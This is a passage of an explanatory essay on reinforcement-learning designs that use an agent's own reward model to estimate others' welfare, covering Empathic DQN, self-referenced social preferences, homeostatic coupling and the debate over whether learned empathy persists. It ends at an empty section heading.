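# Whether empathy built on self-simulation extends to parties unlike the agent

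## Using one's own rewards to judge how others fare

A simulation-based empathy proxy is a term that a designer adds to a learning machine's reward so that the machine takes account of how others fare. To compute the term, the machine uses its own experience to work out how well it would do in the other's place, and treats the result as an estimate of the other's welfare. For example, a robot that works on raised platforms might keep away from edges because it has fallen a few times, and each fall damaged it and reduced its reward. It has no rules about people or other machines. If it applies what it has learned about falls to whoever stands near the edge, pushing them off gets a bad score, so the robot doesn't do it. The example follows a suggestion in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), whose Empathic DQN is an early version of the method. They expected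 a lesson about falls to carry over to most agents with bodies.

What is good or bad for a robot is usually good or bad for others too, but not always. A ledge that would damage a wheeled robot is no danger to a drone, and a puddle that the robot rolls through unharmed may drown a mouse. The open question is whether an estimate based on the robot's own rewards still tracks a party's welfare when that party differs from the robot. A party here means any being or system whose welfare the designer wants the estimate to track.

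### Reinforcement learning on a walkway

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, the agent, learns through trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives from its environment a new state and a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule behind that number, and it scores one step at a time. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. The value function looks further ahead: it estimates the total future reward to be had from a given state. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum

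$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward function and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a walkway of three squares, A, B and C, with a charger beyond C and a drop along one side. (Murphy uses nearly the same example, without the drop.) Reaching the charger earns 1, going over the side earns −1, and either one ends the run. Every other step earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best policy, square C has a value of 1, because the next step reaches the charger. B has a value of 0.9 and A of 0.81. Stepping onto any of the three squares earns a reward of 0, so only the value function shows that C is a better place to be than A.

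If the robot is on A and another machine is on B, the robot can shove past, which sends the other machine over the side, or wait one step while the other moves on to C. Shoving is worth 0.81 to the robot and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A robot that learns only from its own reward will shove, for a gain of 0.081 over waiting, and its calculation does not include the other machine's fall.

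The proxy lets the robot take the other machine's fall into account. The robot applies its own reward function to the other machine's step and gets −1 for the fall, or 0 for an uneventful step. This is the self-referenced estimate, the reward the robot predicts it would have received had the other's experience been its own. The robot multiplies the estimate by a weight $w$ and adds it to the value of its own prospects. Shoving then comes to $0.81 - w$ and waiting stays at 0.729, so any weight above 0.081 makes the robot wait. If the robot also applies its value function, a smaller weight is enough. After an uneventful step the other machine stands on C, which the robot values at 1, or 0.9 after discounting. Waiting then comes to $0.729 + 0.9w$, and the weight needed drops to about 0.043.

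The robot does not start out with these values. In one standard method, temporal difference learning, it nudges the value of the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the nudge. If the robot keeps its values in a simple table, a state it never visits never gets a nudge. That detail matters a good deal once the robot starts to score other parties' situations.

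The other party is often a learner too. In multi-agent training, several agents learn in one environment, and *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assigns each its own reward function and observation. The simplest scheme is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and learns as though it were alone. But an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because the others have updated theirs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this difficulty as the main difference between multi-agent and single-agent learning. An agent's estimate of a location's value can therefore become outdated, no matter which agent is there.

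### Why not use the other's actual reward?

Designers of cooperative agents have often given each agent access to its peers' rewards. This is easy in a simulation, where the experimenter has everyone's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that this signal is rarely available elsewhere. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another, and people cannot directly observe how rewarding an experience was for someone else. An agent could try to infer another's reward from its behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but that takes a lot of computation and requires some assumption about how the other makes decisions.

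The designer could also write the harms into the reward by hand. A cleaning robot would need a penalty for vacuuming the cat, another for tripping a visitor, and others for harms that nobody knows how to list in full. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the list omits a harm. It uses a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen into it. The agent earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.01 per step, and the reward did not account for the person trapped in a vat. An ordinary learner freed that person in 98.7% of the last training episodes when the vat stood on its shortest route, but it freed nobody in a layout where the rescue required a detour. The high rescue rate was therefore a result of the layout, not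 of concern for the person.

Using an agent's own rewards as a proxy for how others fare could cover unlisted harms with a single term, provided the agent has experienced something like them itself. Tong and colleagues gave their agent such an experience by making it stay stuck in any vat it walks into until the episode ends, and they describe this shared experience as the basis of its empathy. Bussmann and colleagues offer the approach as a complement to learning from human preferences, which takes up people's time, and to penalties on an agent's overall impact, which do not single out the interests of others.

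### Estimating and caring

The psychological idea behind the proxy is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon helped found with a 1986 article and Alvin Goldman set out at length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). It holds that people understand other minds largely by using their own thought processes to work through the other person's situation, without needing a stored theory of how minds work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a chess player predicts an opponent's move by imagining having the opponent's beliefs and goals, then deciding what to play as usual.

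The proxy uses only part of this. The chess player imagines having the opponent's goals, whereas the robot on the walkway puts itself in the other's place but keeps its own goals. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also allowed for adjustments for obvious differences between the two people, such as skill. The proxy in its simplest form doesn't make these adjustments.

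A chess player can work out how the game looks to an opponent and still want to win, but the word "empathy" tends to blur the difference between understanding others and wishing them well. Psychologists commonly divide empathy into a cognitive part, recognising and understanding what others feel, and an affective part, sharing the feeling. *Individual differences in emotion regulation* cites behavioural and neural evidence that the two are independent. Neither part amounts to a wish to help. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* distinguishes imagining the pain of someone who has hit a thumb with a hammer from wanting others to fare well for their own sake. Mohamed and colleagues make the distinction most useful for machines, between cognitive empathy, which estimates how another is doing, and motivational empathy, the drive to do something about it.

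In the walkway example, the −1 is the robot's estimate of how the other fares, and the weight $w$ is how much the robot cares. If $w$ is negative, the robot gains by pushing others off ledges, even though its estimate is as accurate as before. A social preference is the rule that turns estimates of others' welfare into part of the agent's own objective, and a bad rule can lead to bad results even when the agent's information is perfect. In one of the games that Mohamed and colleagues used, seven agents share patches of apples and can fire a beam that takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Some of these agents were told their peers' actual rewards and given an aversion to inequality that penalised them for falling behind as well as for getting ahead. They almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their collective return ended at an average of −1,935, even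 though they did not have to estimate how the others were doing.

### From noticing a party to acting on its behalf

The whole calculation has four steps, and each can fail on its own.

1. The agent notices a party. The robot has to register that the thing on square B is another machine and not a crate. Overlooking a party whose welfare matters is a false negative; making way for a shop-window dummy is a false positive.
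2. It maps the party's situation. The robot's reward function accepts only the kind of input the robot itself receives, so something has to turn "a machine over there, near the edge" into "me, on B, near the edge".
3. It values that situation with its own reward function or value function.
4. It weighs the result against its own reward, which is the job of $w$ on the walkway.

Experimenters have tended to supply much of the first two steps themselves. Bussmann and colleagues wrote the code that located the other party and built the swapped view, even when the other party was outside the agent's field of vision. They call this requirement "onerous". Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent its peers' observations and actions during training. Good results under these conditions are therefore mostly evidence about valuing and weighing.

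### Unlike bodies, goals and observations

The same event can affect two parties differently because their bodies differ, as with the drone at the ledge and the mouse in the puddle. Their goals can differ too. A robot may earn reward by plugging itself into a wall socket, but, as Bussmann and colleagues note, a cat does not. Even identical machines can have different observations. In some of Mohamed and colleagues' games, each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, so it had to judge a peer's position from a view it might never have had.

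Each of these is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learned function was trained on and those it is later applied to. The robot fits its functions to its own history and then uses them on someone else's. Mohamed and colleagues write down the condition under which this recovers the other's actual reward. For every agent $j$ the same rule $R$ must hold,

$$r_j = R(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

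where $o_j$ is what agent $j$ observes, $a_j$ its action and $o'_j$ its next observation. The other's step must also show the rewarded event and resemble steps that the judging agent has been through. If the rule differs between agents, the estimate becomes the reward the judge would have received in the other's place, which may have little to do with how the other is faring.

The shift takes a different form in each case. When the other party has a different body, some of the reward model's inputs may not exist. A mouse has no battery charge or wheel speed, so the mapping has to invent values for them, and even with sensible values the model can't account for the risk of drowning. A different goal is harder to detect because the input can look familiar. A cat beside a socket maps neatly onto a robot beside a socket, so a test for strange inputs would not flag it. The robot's value function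 would still give the cat a high score for being there, and a robot with a large enough $w$ might go to some trouble to move cats towards sockets. When the observations differ, the reward rule may be correct for both parties, but the model has not been trained on such views. A neural network will still output a number for them, and may give no sign that the number is a guess.

More experience helps with the last of these but much less with the other two. The agent has only experienced situations as itself. If its body and goals never varied, it cannot learn from its data how reward depends on them, however much it collects.

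Agents with the same design can also have different histories. In another of the games, agents must clean a river so that apples will grow, and Mohamed and colleagues noticed that an agent that only cleans may stop seeing apple rewards. Its reward model could then lose the ability to detect a reward when a peer eats, so they had each agent keep rehearsing its own rewarded steps. The same problem arises on the walkway if one of two robots of the same make has never gone over the side and still has its starting guess of 0 for the reward of a fall. When that robot comes up behind the other and judges by its reward model alone, shoving scores 0.81 and waiting 0.729, and no weight $w$, however large, will make it wait.

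## Three ways to build the proxy, and the likeness each assumes

The walkway robot could score the other machine's step, the square where that step left it, or the condition of its body, such as its remaining charge. Researchers have built a learner around each of these quantities and tested it mostly on parties that closely resemble the learner, with which the proxy does fairly well. How well these results apply to a mouse or a drone depends on the likenesses that the experimenters built into their games, some of which are easy to overlook.

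### Empathic DQN: trading places

Empathic DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Bussmann and colleagues train two of these networks together. The first, $Q$, learns to estimate only the agent's own future reward. The second, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, learns to estimate a mixture of the agent's future reward and the other party's, and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{\text{emp}}$ value.

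After each step the agent has a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. A program also constructs a swapped state $\tilde{s}'$, the same scene with the agent and the other party in each other's places. Training then moves each network's output towards a target. For the self-centred network the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For the empathic network it is

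$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}', a')$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how selfish the agent is. At 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at 0 it works only for the other party's good, as measured by the agent's own network.

The other party's share of this target counts only the value of the position the step leaves it in, not the reward for the step itself. On the walkway with $\beta = 0.5$, shoving scores 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, because a machine that has fallen off has no future to value. Waiting scores 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8145. The robot therefore waits, as it would at any $\beta$ below about 0.92. The −1 for the fall never enters the sum, so only the other machine's lost future counts against shoving. A brief harm that leaves its victim somewhere just as good would count only in advance, and only if the agent has learned that the position just before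 it is dangerous.

The $\max$ in the formula also assumes that the other party is as skilled as the learner, but in both experiments the other party moved at random.

In one of them, a robot shares a small grid of squares with a cat. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot's run ends, and a harmed cat leaves the room. This gives a selfish robot a reason to attack, since the cat is the only danger. Bussmann and colleagues found that more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and found it easier to survive. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. An ordinary DQN with a hand-written penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned to leave it alone, so in a world this small the proxy achieved roughly what adding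 that penalty could.

The cat, though, has the same size and moves as the robot, and the same rule determines when it is harmed. Whatever the robot has learned about approaching from below therefore applies exactly to the cat.

In the other experiment, which tests sharing, a robot and a human move around a grid that contains nine batteries. Each collector's first battery is worth 1.0, their second 0.9, and so on, so a robot with eight would gain 0.2 from the ninth, while a human with none would gain 1.0. Bussmann and colleagues measured fairness as twice the smaller of the two total values divided by their sum, which gives 0 if one party takes everything and 1 for an even split. (Five batteries against four would score about 0.92.) A selfishness of 0.5 gave the most equal shares. At 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human.

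This worked because each party's square in the robot's input showed its need, as the number of batteries it held. When the program put the robot in the human's place, the robot took on the human's count too. If the counts had been hidden, a human with eight batteries would have looked the same as a human with none, and the swap would have left out the one fact that made sharing worthwhile.

Empathic DQN therefore assumes that the same things reward both parties equally, and that the learner could have had the view redrawn around the other's square. It also needs hand-written code to find the other party and make the swap. In *EMOTE* (2023), a later design by Manisha Senadeera and colleagues, the agent learns the transformation, and a hand-written swap serves only as a benchmark.

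### Self-referenced preferences: scoring each step

Mohamed and colleagues avoid the swap by handing each agent its peers' own observations and actions during training. The agent lacks only the peers' rewards, and it fills them in with a model of its own. Agent $i$ fits a function $f_i$ to its own experience, by making the squared error

$$\left(f_i(o_i, a_i, o'_i) - r_i\right)^2$$

as small as it can, and then runs the same function on a peer's step:

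$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

The output is the self-referenced estimate of the peer's reward.

A single step says little about who is doing well, so the agent keeps a running trace for everyone, itself included:

$$e_{ij}^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{ij}^{t-1} + \hat{r}_{ij}^t$$

Here $\lambda$, another number between 0 and 1, makes old rewards fade faster. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, an apple would add 1 to the trace when eaten and still count for 0.35 ten steps later. The trace comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), in which Edward Hughes and colleagues computed it from everyone's actual rewards and made agents averse to inequality. In groups of five agents that were averse to being ahead of the others, two did much of the cleaning of a shared river and the group did well. Mohamed and colleagues use that design as one of their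 true-reward learners, the comparison agents that receive their peers' actual rewards.

A trace has an obvious blind spot. An agent that has spent the last fifty steps cleaning the river has earned nothing and looks badly off, although apples are about to grow for it. The look-ahead corrects for this by adding the judging agent's own value function $V_i$, applied to the peer's next observation:

$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + w_V\,\gamma V_i(o_j^{t+1}), \qquad w_V = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

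The factor $w_V$ puts the two terms on one scale. An agent that earned a steady reward $r$ forever would have a trace of $r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ and a value of $r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying the value by $w_V$ makes them equal. The value term, like the peer estimate in Empathic DQN, measures what the judge could expect in the peer's position.

The estimates then go into a social preference. The simplest is benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average $x$. Aversion to inequality subtracts a penalty for falling behind and another for getting ahead:

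$$F_i = -\frac{w_{\text{behind}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_{ij}-x_{ii},0)\;-\;\frac{w_{\text{ahead}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_{ii}-x_{ij},0)$$

with $N$ the number of agents and a separate weight for each penalty.

There are two places to put the result. The designer can add $F_i$ to the agent's reward, in which case the value function learns from the altered reward too, and a bad estimate does damage twice. Or the designer can leave the reward alone and change how the agent learns from it. The agents all use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely when things went better after it than the value function predicted, and less likely when they went worse. In the policy-update version, the agent computes the same kind of surprise for each peer,

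$$\hat{\delta}_{ij} = \hat{r}_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o'_j) - V_i(o_j)$$

accumulates it over the following steps, and (for benevolence) adds a multiple of the peers' average to its own. An action then gains credit if the peers' situations turned out better than expected after it.

Mohamed and colleagues tested all this on three games, using three measures. Collective return is the sum of everyone's returns. The poorest agent's return shows whether any agent has done badly. Nash welfare is roughly the geometric mean of the returns, so it drops sharply when anyone ends up with almost nothing. Five agents with 300 apples each have a Nash welfare of 300. If one has none and the others have 375 each, the total is the same but Nash welfare falls to about 114.

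The table gives averages over eight runs. Mohamed and colleagues had chosen the settings in separate tuning runs, based on collective return. Plain PPO has no social preference.

| Game | Learner | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room (5 agents) | Plain PPO | −0.25 | −0.25 | 4.95 |
| | Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | −1.0 | 6.96 |
| | Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 15.75 | −1.0 | 6.78 |
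| | Inequality-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | −1.0 | 6.96 |
| | Inequality-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 17.0 | −1.0 | 6.96 |
| Clean Up (5 agents) | Plain PPO | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| | Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| | Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| | Inequality-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| | Inequality-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
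| Commons Harvest (7 agents) | Plain PPO | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| | Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| | Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |
| | Inequality-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| | Inequality-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |

In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and everyone standing at it receives a reward of 10. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Plain PPO agents never learn to pull, since pulling only rewards other agents. Agents with self-referenced estimates can learn it, because an agent that has gone through the door once can use its own model to estimate the reward when a peer goes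 through.

But an agent has to get through a door first. When the benevolent estimate went into the reward without the look-ahead, the agents earned exactly 0. None had reached an open door, so no reward model had an example of the reward, and the social term stayed at zero. The walkway robot that has never fallen has the same problem. Adding the look-ahead got these agents moving, because the value function assigned different values to different positions before any of them had led to a reward.

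Escape Room also shows that a high total can be a poor measure of welfare. In every group that solved it, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, and used it to discount the gains of an agent that had been ahead. With this record and aversion to inequality, the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode and the total fell to 13.1. Bad estimates explained little of the shortfall, since giving benevolent agents a shared record of true returns barely helped. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull, and the number pulling at once was about what independent coin tosses would produce.

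In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, agents get no reward for cleaning. Of the learners in the table, the benevolent agents with true rewards gathered the most apples but divided them least evenly. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing for the whole run. The inequality-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead gathered about 12% fewer apples but divided them almost evenly.

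These agents, which had to guess the rewards, also gathered more apples than the inequality-averse agents given the true ones, 1,353 to 964. The look-ahead probably explains much of the gap, because the true-reward learners didn't have it. When agents are compared by traces alone, one that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, and it stops eating if it strongly dislikes being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled the harvest of their own inequality-averse agents, so without it those agents would have gathered fewer apples than the ones with true rewards.

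Fairness seems to depend more here on where the estimate enters the learning than on whether agents use estimates or true rewards. The poorest of the benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update got 83 apples, while the poorest of those with true rewards got none. When the same kind of estimate went into the reward, the group gathered 1,512 apples, but the poorest again got nothing. The method also has to suit the preference. Aversion to inequality failed in the Escape Room policy update, where being ahead only shifts weight between scores and never penalizes the agent. In Clean Up, benevolent agents gathered about 300 fewer apples with the look-ahead, apparently because it credits them with benefits that nobody has produced yet.

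The estimates did worst in Commons Harvest, the game with the beam. Apples regrow only near other apples, so an agent that strips a patch destroys it for everyone. With estimates in the policy update, benevolent agents gathered about twice as many apples as plain PPO agents and ate them about four times later on average, which left the patches time to regrow. When a benevolent agent strips a patch, its value function assigns lower values to its peers' positions, which reduces the credit for that action. Using true rewards raised the total further, to 657 apples, but a single agent got about 560 of them. The reward model was also weakest in this game. It relied on image features learned for the policy, and the beam's large penalty dominated what it learned.

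Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about other agents. In Commons Harvest, it had the highest Nash welfare of any learner, 42, and its poorest agent collected 31 apples, more than the poorest agent under any other learner. An even split in this game is therefore poor evidence of concern for others. The collective return is somewhat better evidence, at 416 apples against the control's 302, but the margins of error overlap.

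These results assume that the agents are closely alike. The same reward rule applies to every agent, and each agent's observation is centred on itself. In Commons Harvest, the observation also turns with the agent's direction of travel, and shows the agent in one fixed colour and everyone else in another. In the main experiments, the window covers the whole map from any position. To the reward model, a peer's view is therefore equivalent to one the agent could have had a moment earlier. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed these conditions in separate tests, with a smaller window and with agents that valued apples unequally.

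### Homeostatic coupling: sharing a partner's need

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, start from the body. Each of their agents is a homeostat, a system that works to keep some internal quantity, here energy, near a set point. Its drive $D$ measures how far the quantity has strayed from that point, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

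$$r_{t+1} = c\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

with $c$ a scaling constant. Eating when hungry pays, and sitting comfortably at the set point pays nothing. To make one agent respond to another's need, Yoshida and Man replace its drive with

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

Their simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent has a 10% chance per step of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent remains Low for ten steps in a row. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low.

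A Possessor that cares only about its own drive should always eat, because eating guarantees that it will be High on the next step, while passing leaves it a 10% chance of going hungry. Feeding a Low Partner reduces the Partner's drive by 2.94, and with the coupling, half of that reduction, 1.47, counts as the Possessor's gain. A High Possessor's expected loss from passing, looking one step ahead, is only about 0.29.

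Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs each. A Possessor with neither the coupling nor a view of the Partner's energy rarely passed food. One with only the view behaved much the same, and its episodes stayed short. One with only the coupling kept both agents fed by passing food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. One with both helped mainly when the Partner was Low. Yoshida and Man (2024) had already found this pattern with the same formula and weight in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. The pattern also held when the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a row of five squares and carry it back.

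In the food-sharing task, seeing the Partner's need did not lead the uncoupled Possessor to share, which is not very surprising because its reward does not depend on the Partner's energy. It loses no reward even when the episode ends, since a well-fed agent has no more drive to reduce. A third task, set in an open two-dimensional field, is a slightly fairer test. Either agent may have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food, so each has a selfish reason to keep the other alive. Agents that only saw each other's energy still didn't learn to help, but this selfish reason was weak. An agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount of 0.99 per step, anything more than a few hundred steps away hardly counts.

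Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found the same split between knowing and caring in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Their agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each agent modeled its opponent with the same structure it used to model itself. It gave the opponent's payoff a weight between 0 and 1 and put the remainder on its own. At a weight of zero, learning more about the opponent did not materially increase cooperation, but strong weights on both sides sustained it. The payoffs may explain this. In a single round, an agent with a weight above 0.4 gets a higher weighted payoff by cooperating, whatever its opponent does. Two such agents will therefore both cooperate, but an opponent with a lower weight can defect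 and take the 5 every time. Albarracin and colleagues found this kind of exploitation when the weights were very unequal.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the homeostatic version as a small hand-written controller with no learning, so that every step of the calculation could be inspected. In a one-step food-sharing task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91. Passing raised the partner's final energy from 0.19 to 0.44 and lowered the agent's own from 0.79 to 0.54. The agent stopped helping when the controller was given a wrong signal of the partner's energy. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when staying alive used little energy. When it used more, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue. So 0.5 is not a special value, and a weight that produces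 helping in one task may not do so in another.

Coupling may not be a different mechanism from a social reward. Putting the coupled drive into Yoshida and Man's reward formula gives the agent's own reward plus half of the fall in the partner's drive, which is benevolence with a weight of 0.5. Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabelled bonus, because the partner's distress alters the agent's own regulation before the planner scores anything. But one of the four quantities in the planner's score is the combined distress of agent and partner, so the difference seems small.

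The algebra also affects what the main experiments can show about self-simulation, because a Possessor that receives the Partner's energy directly from the simulator has little to estimate and is close to a true-reward learner. In a further experiment by Yoshida and Man, the Possessor came closer to using a simulation-based proxy. It inferred the Partner's energy from an outward display, using a decoder trained on the Possessor's own displays, and still learned to share.

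In either case the design assumes that both parties have the same physiology. Partner and Possessor have the same kind of energy, the same set point and the same rule for turning a shortfall into drive, and a unit of food has the same effect on each. An agent coupled in this way to a hibernating animal would mistake the animal's slow metabolism for distress and keep trying to feed it.

### The assumptions side by side

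The design of the games ensured that these assumptions held. In the table, "identification" means both picking out the other party and connecting its data to the agent's own functions.

| Design | Shared reward function | Agent-centred observations | Identical physiology | Hand-built identification of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | Yes, for every reward the agent projects | Yes; a program redraws the view around the other's square | In effect: one collision rule, one scale of battery value | Yes; code finds the other party and swaps the two |
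| Self-referenced preferences | Yes, if the estimate is to match the peer's actual reward | Yes; each peer's own view arrives ready-made | No internal state in the model, but all agents have the same body and actions | Yes; the simulation supplies a separate record for each peer |
| Homeostatic coupling | Yes, as a shared drive function | Not needed; the agent receives or infers an energy level | Yes; same energy variable and set point | Yes; the designer specifies the partner in advance |

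## Which things the agent treats as others at all

In all three designs, the experimenters told the agent who the others were. A robot outside a simulation has to work this out from camera pixels, some of which belong to a machine, some to a crate and some to a mouse. If the robot never treats the mouse as a party, it won't estimate the mouse's welfare at all. Even if it does at first, a robot that keeps learning may learn to stop responding to the mouse.

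### Whether concern for others comes free

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) argues roughly that designers may not need to build in concern for others, because learning produces it anyway. An agent senses far more detail than its rewards can label, so it cannot find out by experience how rewarding every possible situation is. It therefore learns a world model, which compresses what it senses into an internal code, and a reward model, which predicts reward from that code. A good compression uses one concept of eating for everyone, since a separate set of concepts for the self would take at least twice the storage and data. The code for "someone else eats" is then close to the code for "I eat", and a reward model that varies smoothly will assign some reward to both. As a result, an agent with a purely selfish reward function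 mistakenly comes to care a little about others.

If this is right, the more another party resembles the agent, the closer the two codes are and the stronger the spillover. Millidge cites people's greater empathy for in-groups and closely related species as consistent with this. For a robot, spillover would be strongest toward robots of the same make and weakest toward the parties least like it, such as a mouse.

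Small neural networks do form shared codes of this kind under some conditions. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained networks to play Frog in a game where Frog and Toad hop along together and both stall if either runs out of energy. Wyrick measured how much each unit's activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller rise as the unit's score. The highest-scoring networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of roughly ten units, which fits the idea that networks with limited space will share concepts. But the game's input marked distress with the same number for either character, so some of the sharing existed before training. The low-scoring examples had also learned the game less well. Wyrick trained the networks on labelled examples of the right move, including when to help Toad, so the experiment could not show whether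 a selfish reward would also lead an agent to help others, or for how long.

The main dispute is over how long the spillover lasts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that spillover is a prediction of reward, and that the predicted reward never arrives. He raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's post and set it out in full in *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024).

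In an example Byrnes has used elsewhere, an agent values being about to eat a cookie at 10. Because of spillover, it also puts a value of 2 on Joe being about to eat one. Joe eats the cookie and the agent's reward is 0. Temporal difference learning now lowers the value towards what actually came. With a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing further to expect, each of Joe's cookies removes a tenth of what is left, and after twenty of them the agent's interest in Joe's cookies is down to

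$$2 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.24$$

After fifty it is about 0.01.

Shared concepts slow the loss of the spillover but don't prevent it. Suppose the agent's estimate is the sum of two weights, 2 for a cookie being eaten by anyone and 8 for the eater being the agent itself. Joe's cookies lower the first weight. The agent's own cookies then turn out better than predicted, which raises both weights. If the two kinds of cookie alternate, and each weight in use moves by a tenth of the error, about 0.67 of the original 2 is left after twenty rounds and about 0.03 after a hundred. The weights end up at 0 and 10, so the agent no longer cares whether Joe gets a cookie, even though it still uses the same concept of a cookie for itself and for Joe.

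Byrnes accepts that the shared concept survives and denies only that the shared motivation does. The post gives the example of a child who loves tofu and may expect to love feta because the two look alike. After the first bite, the child's love of tofu no longer makes feta appealing. An adult can tell "I am eating" from "Ahmed is eating" even more easily, since only the first relieves the adult's hunger.

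Yet people do wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes explains that tensing the stomach takes little effort, while being hit unprepared can do real harm, so if some sign precedes a blow only 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing whenever the sign appears. A sensible learning rule would hardly update on such false alarms. This doesn't support the larger claim, because people also make drastic changes to their lives for others, and a false alarm that led to such large sacrifices would be corrected.

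Millidge replied in the comments that people do become desensitised to both good and bad sights, so some of the predicted decay is real. Another answer was that the brain may pass the spillover signal to a further mechanism, which checks whether the other is a friend or an enemy and then issues real reward or punishment. Millidge also agreed that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, and presented it as a starting point that designers could strengthen, for instance by editing an agent's internal codes to bring humans closer to itself (self-other overlap training attempts something similar in language models). These answers are reasonable but concede a lot, because if a further mechanism has to issue real reward, lasting concern is no longer an automatic by-product of learning.

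Byrnes's argument also requires that the agent keep learning, that it see others' experiences often enough, and that those experiences enter its training with a reward of 0. An agent whose reward model is frozen before it meets Joe would keep its spillover indefinitely. A simulation-based empathy proxy also breaks these conditions, by design. Mohamed and colleagues fit each reward model only to the agent's own steps, so a peer's apple never enters the training data as an apple with a reward of 0. The model's estimate then goes into the agent's reward or its policy update, so the agent does receive a signal when the peer eats, for as long as the designer keeps computing it.

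But keeping Joe's steps out of the training data and scoring them afterwards requires knowing which steps are Joe's, so engineers can make the signal last only for parties that have already been identified.

### A dedicated trigger

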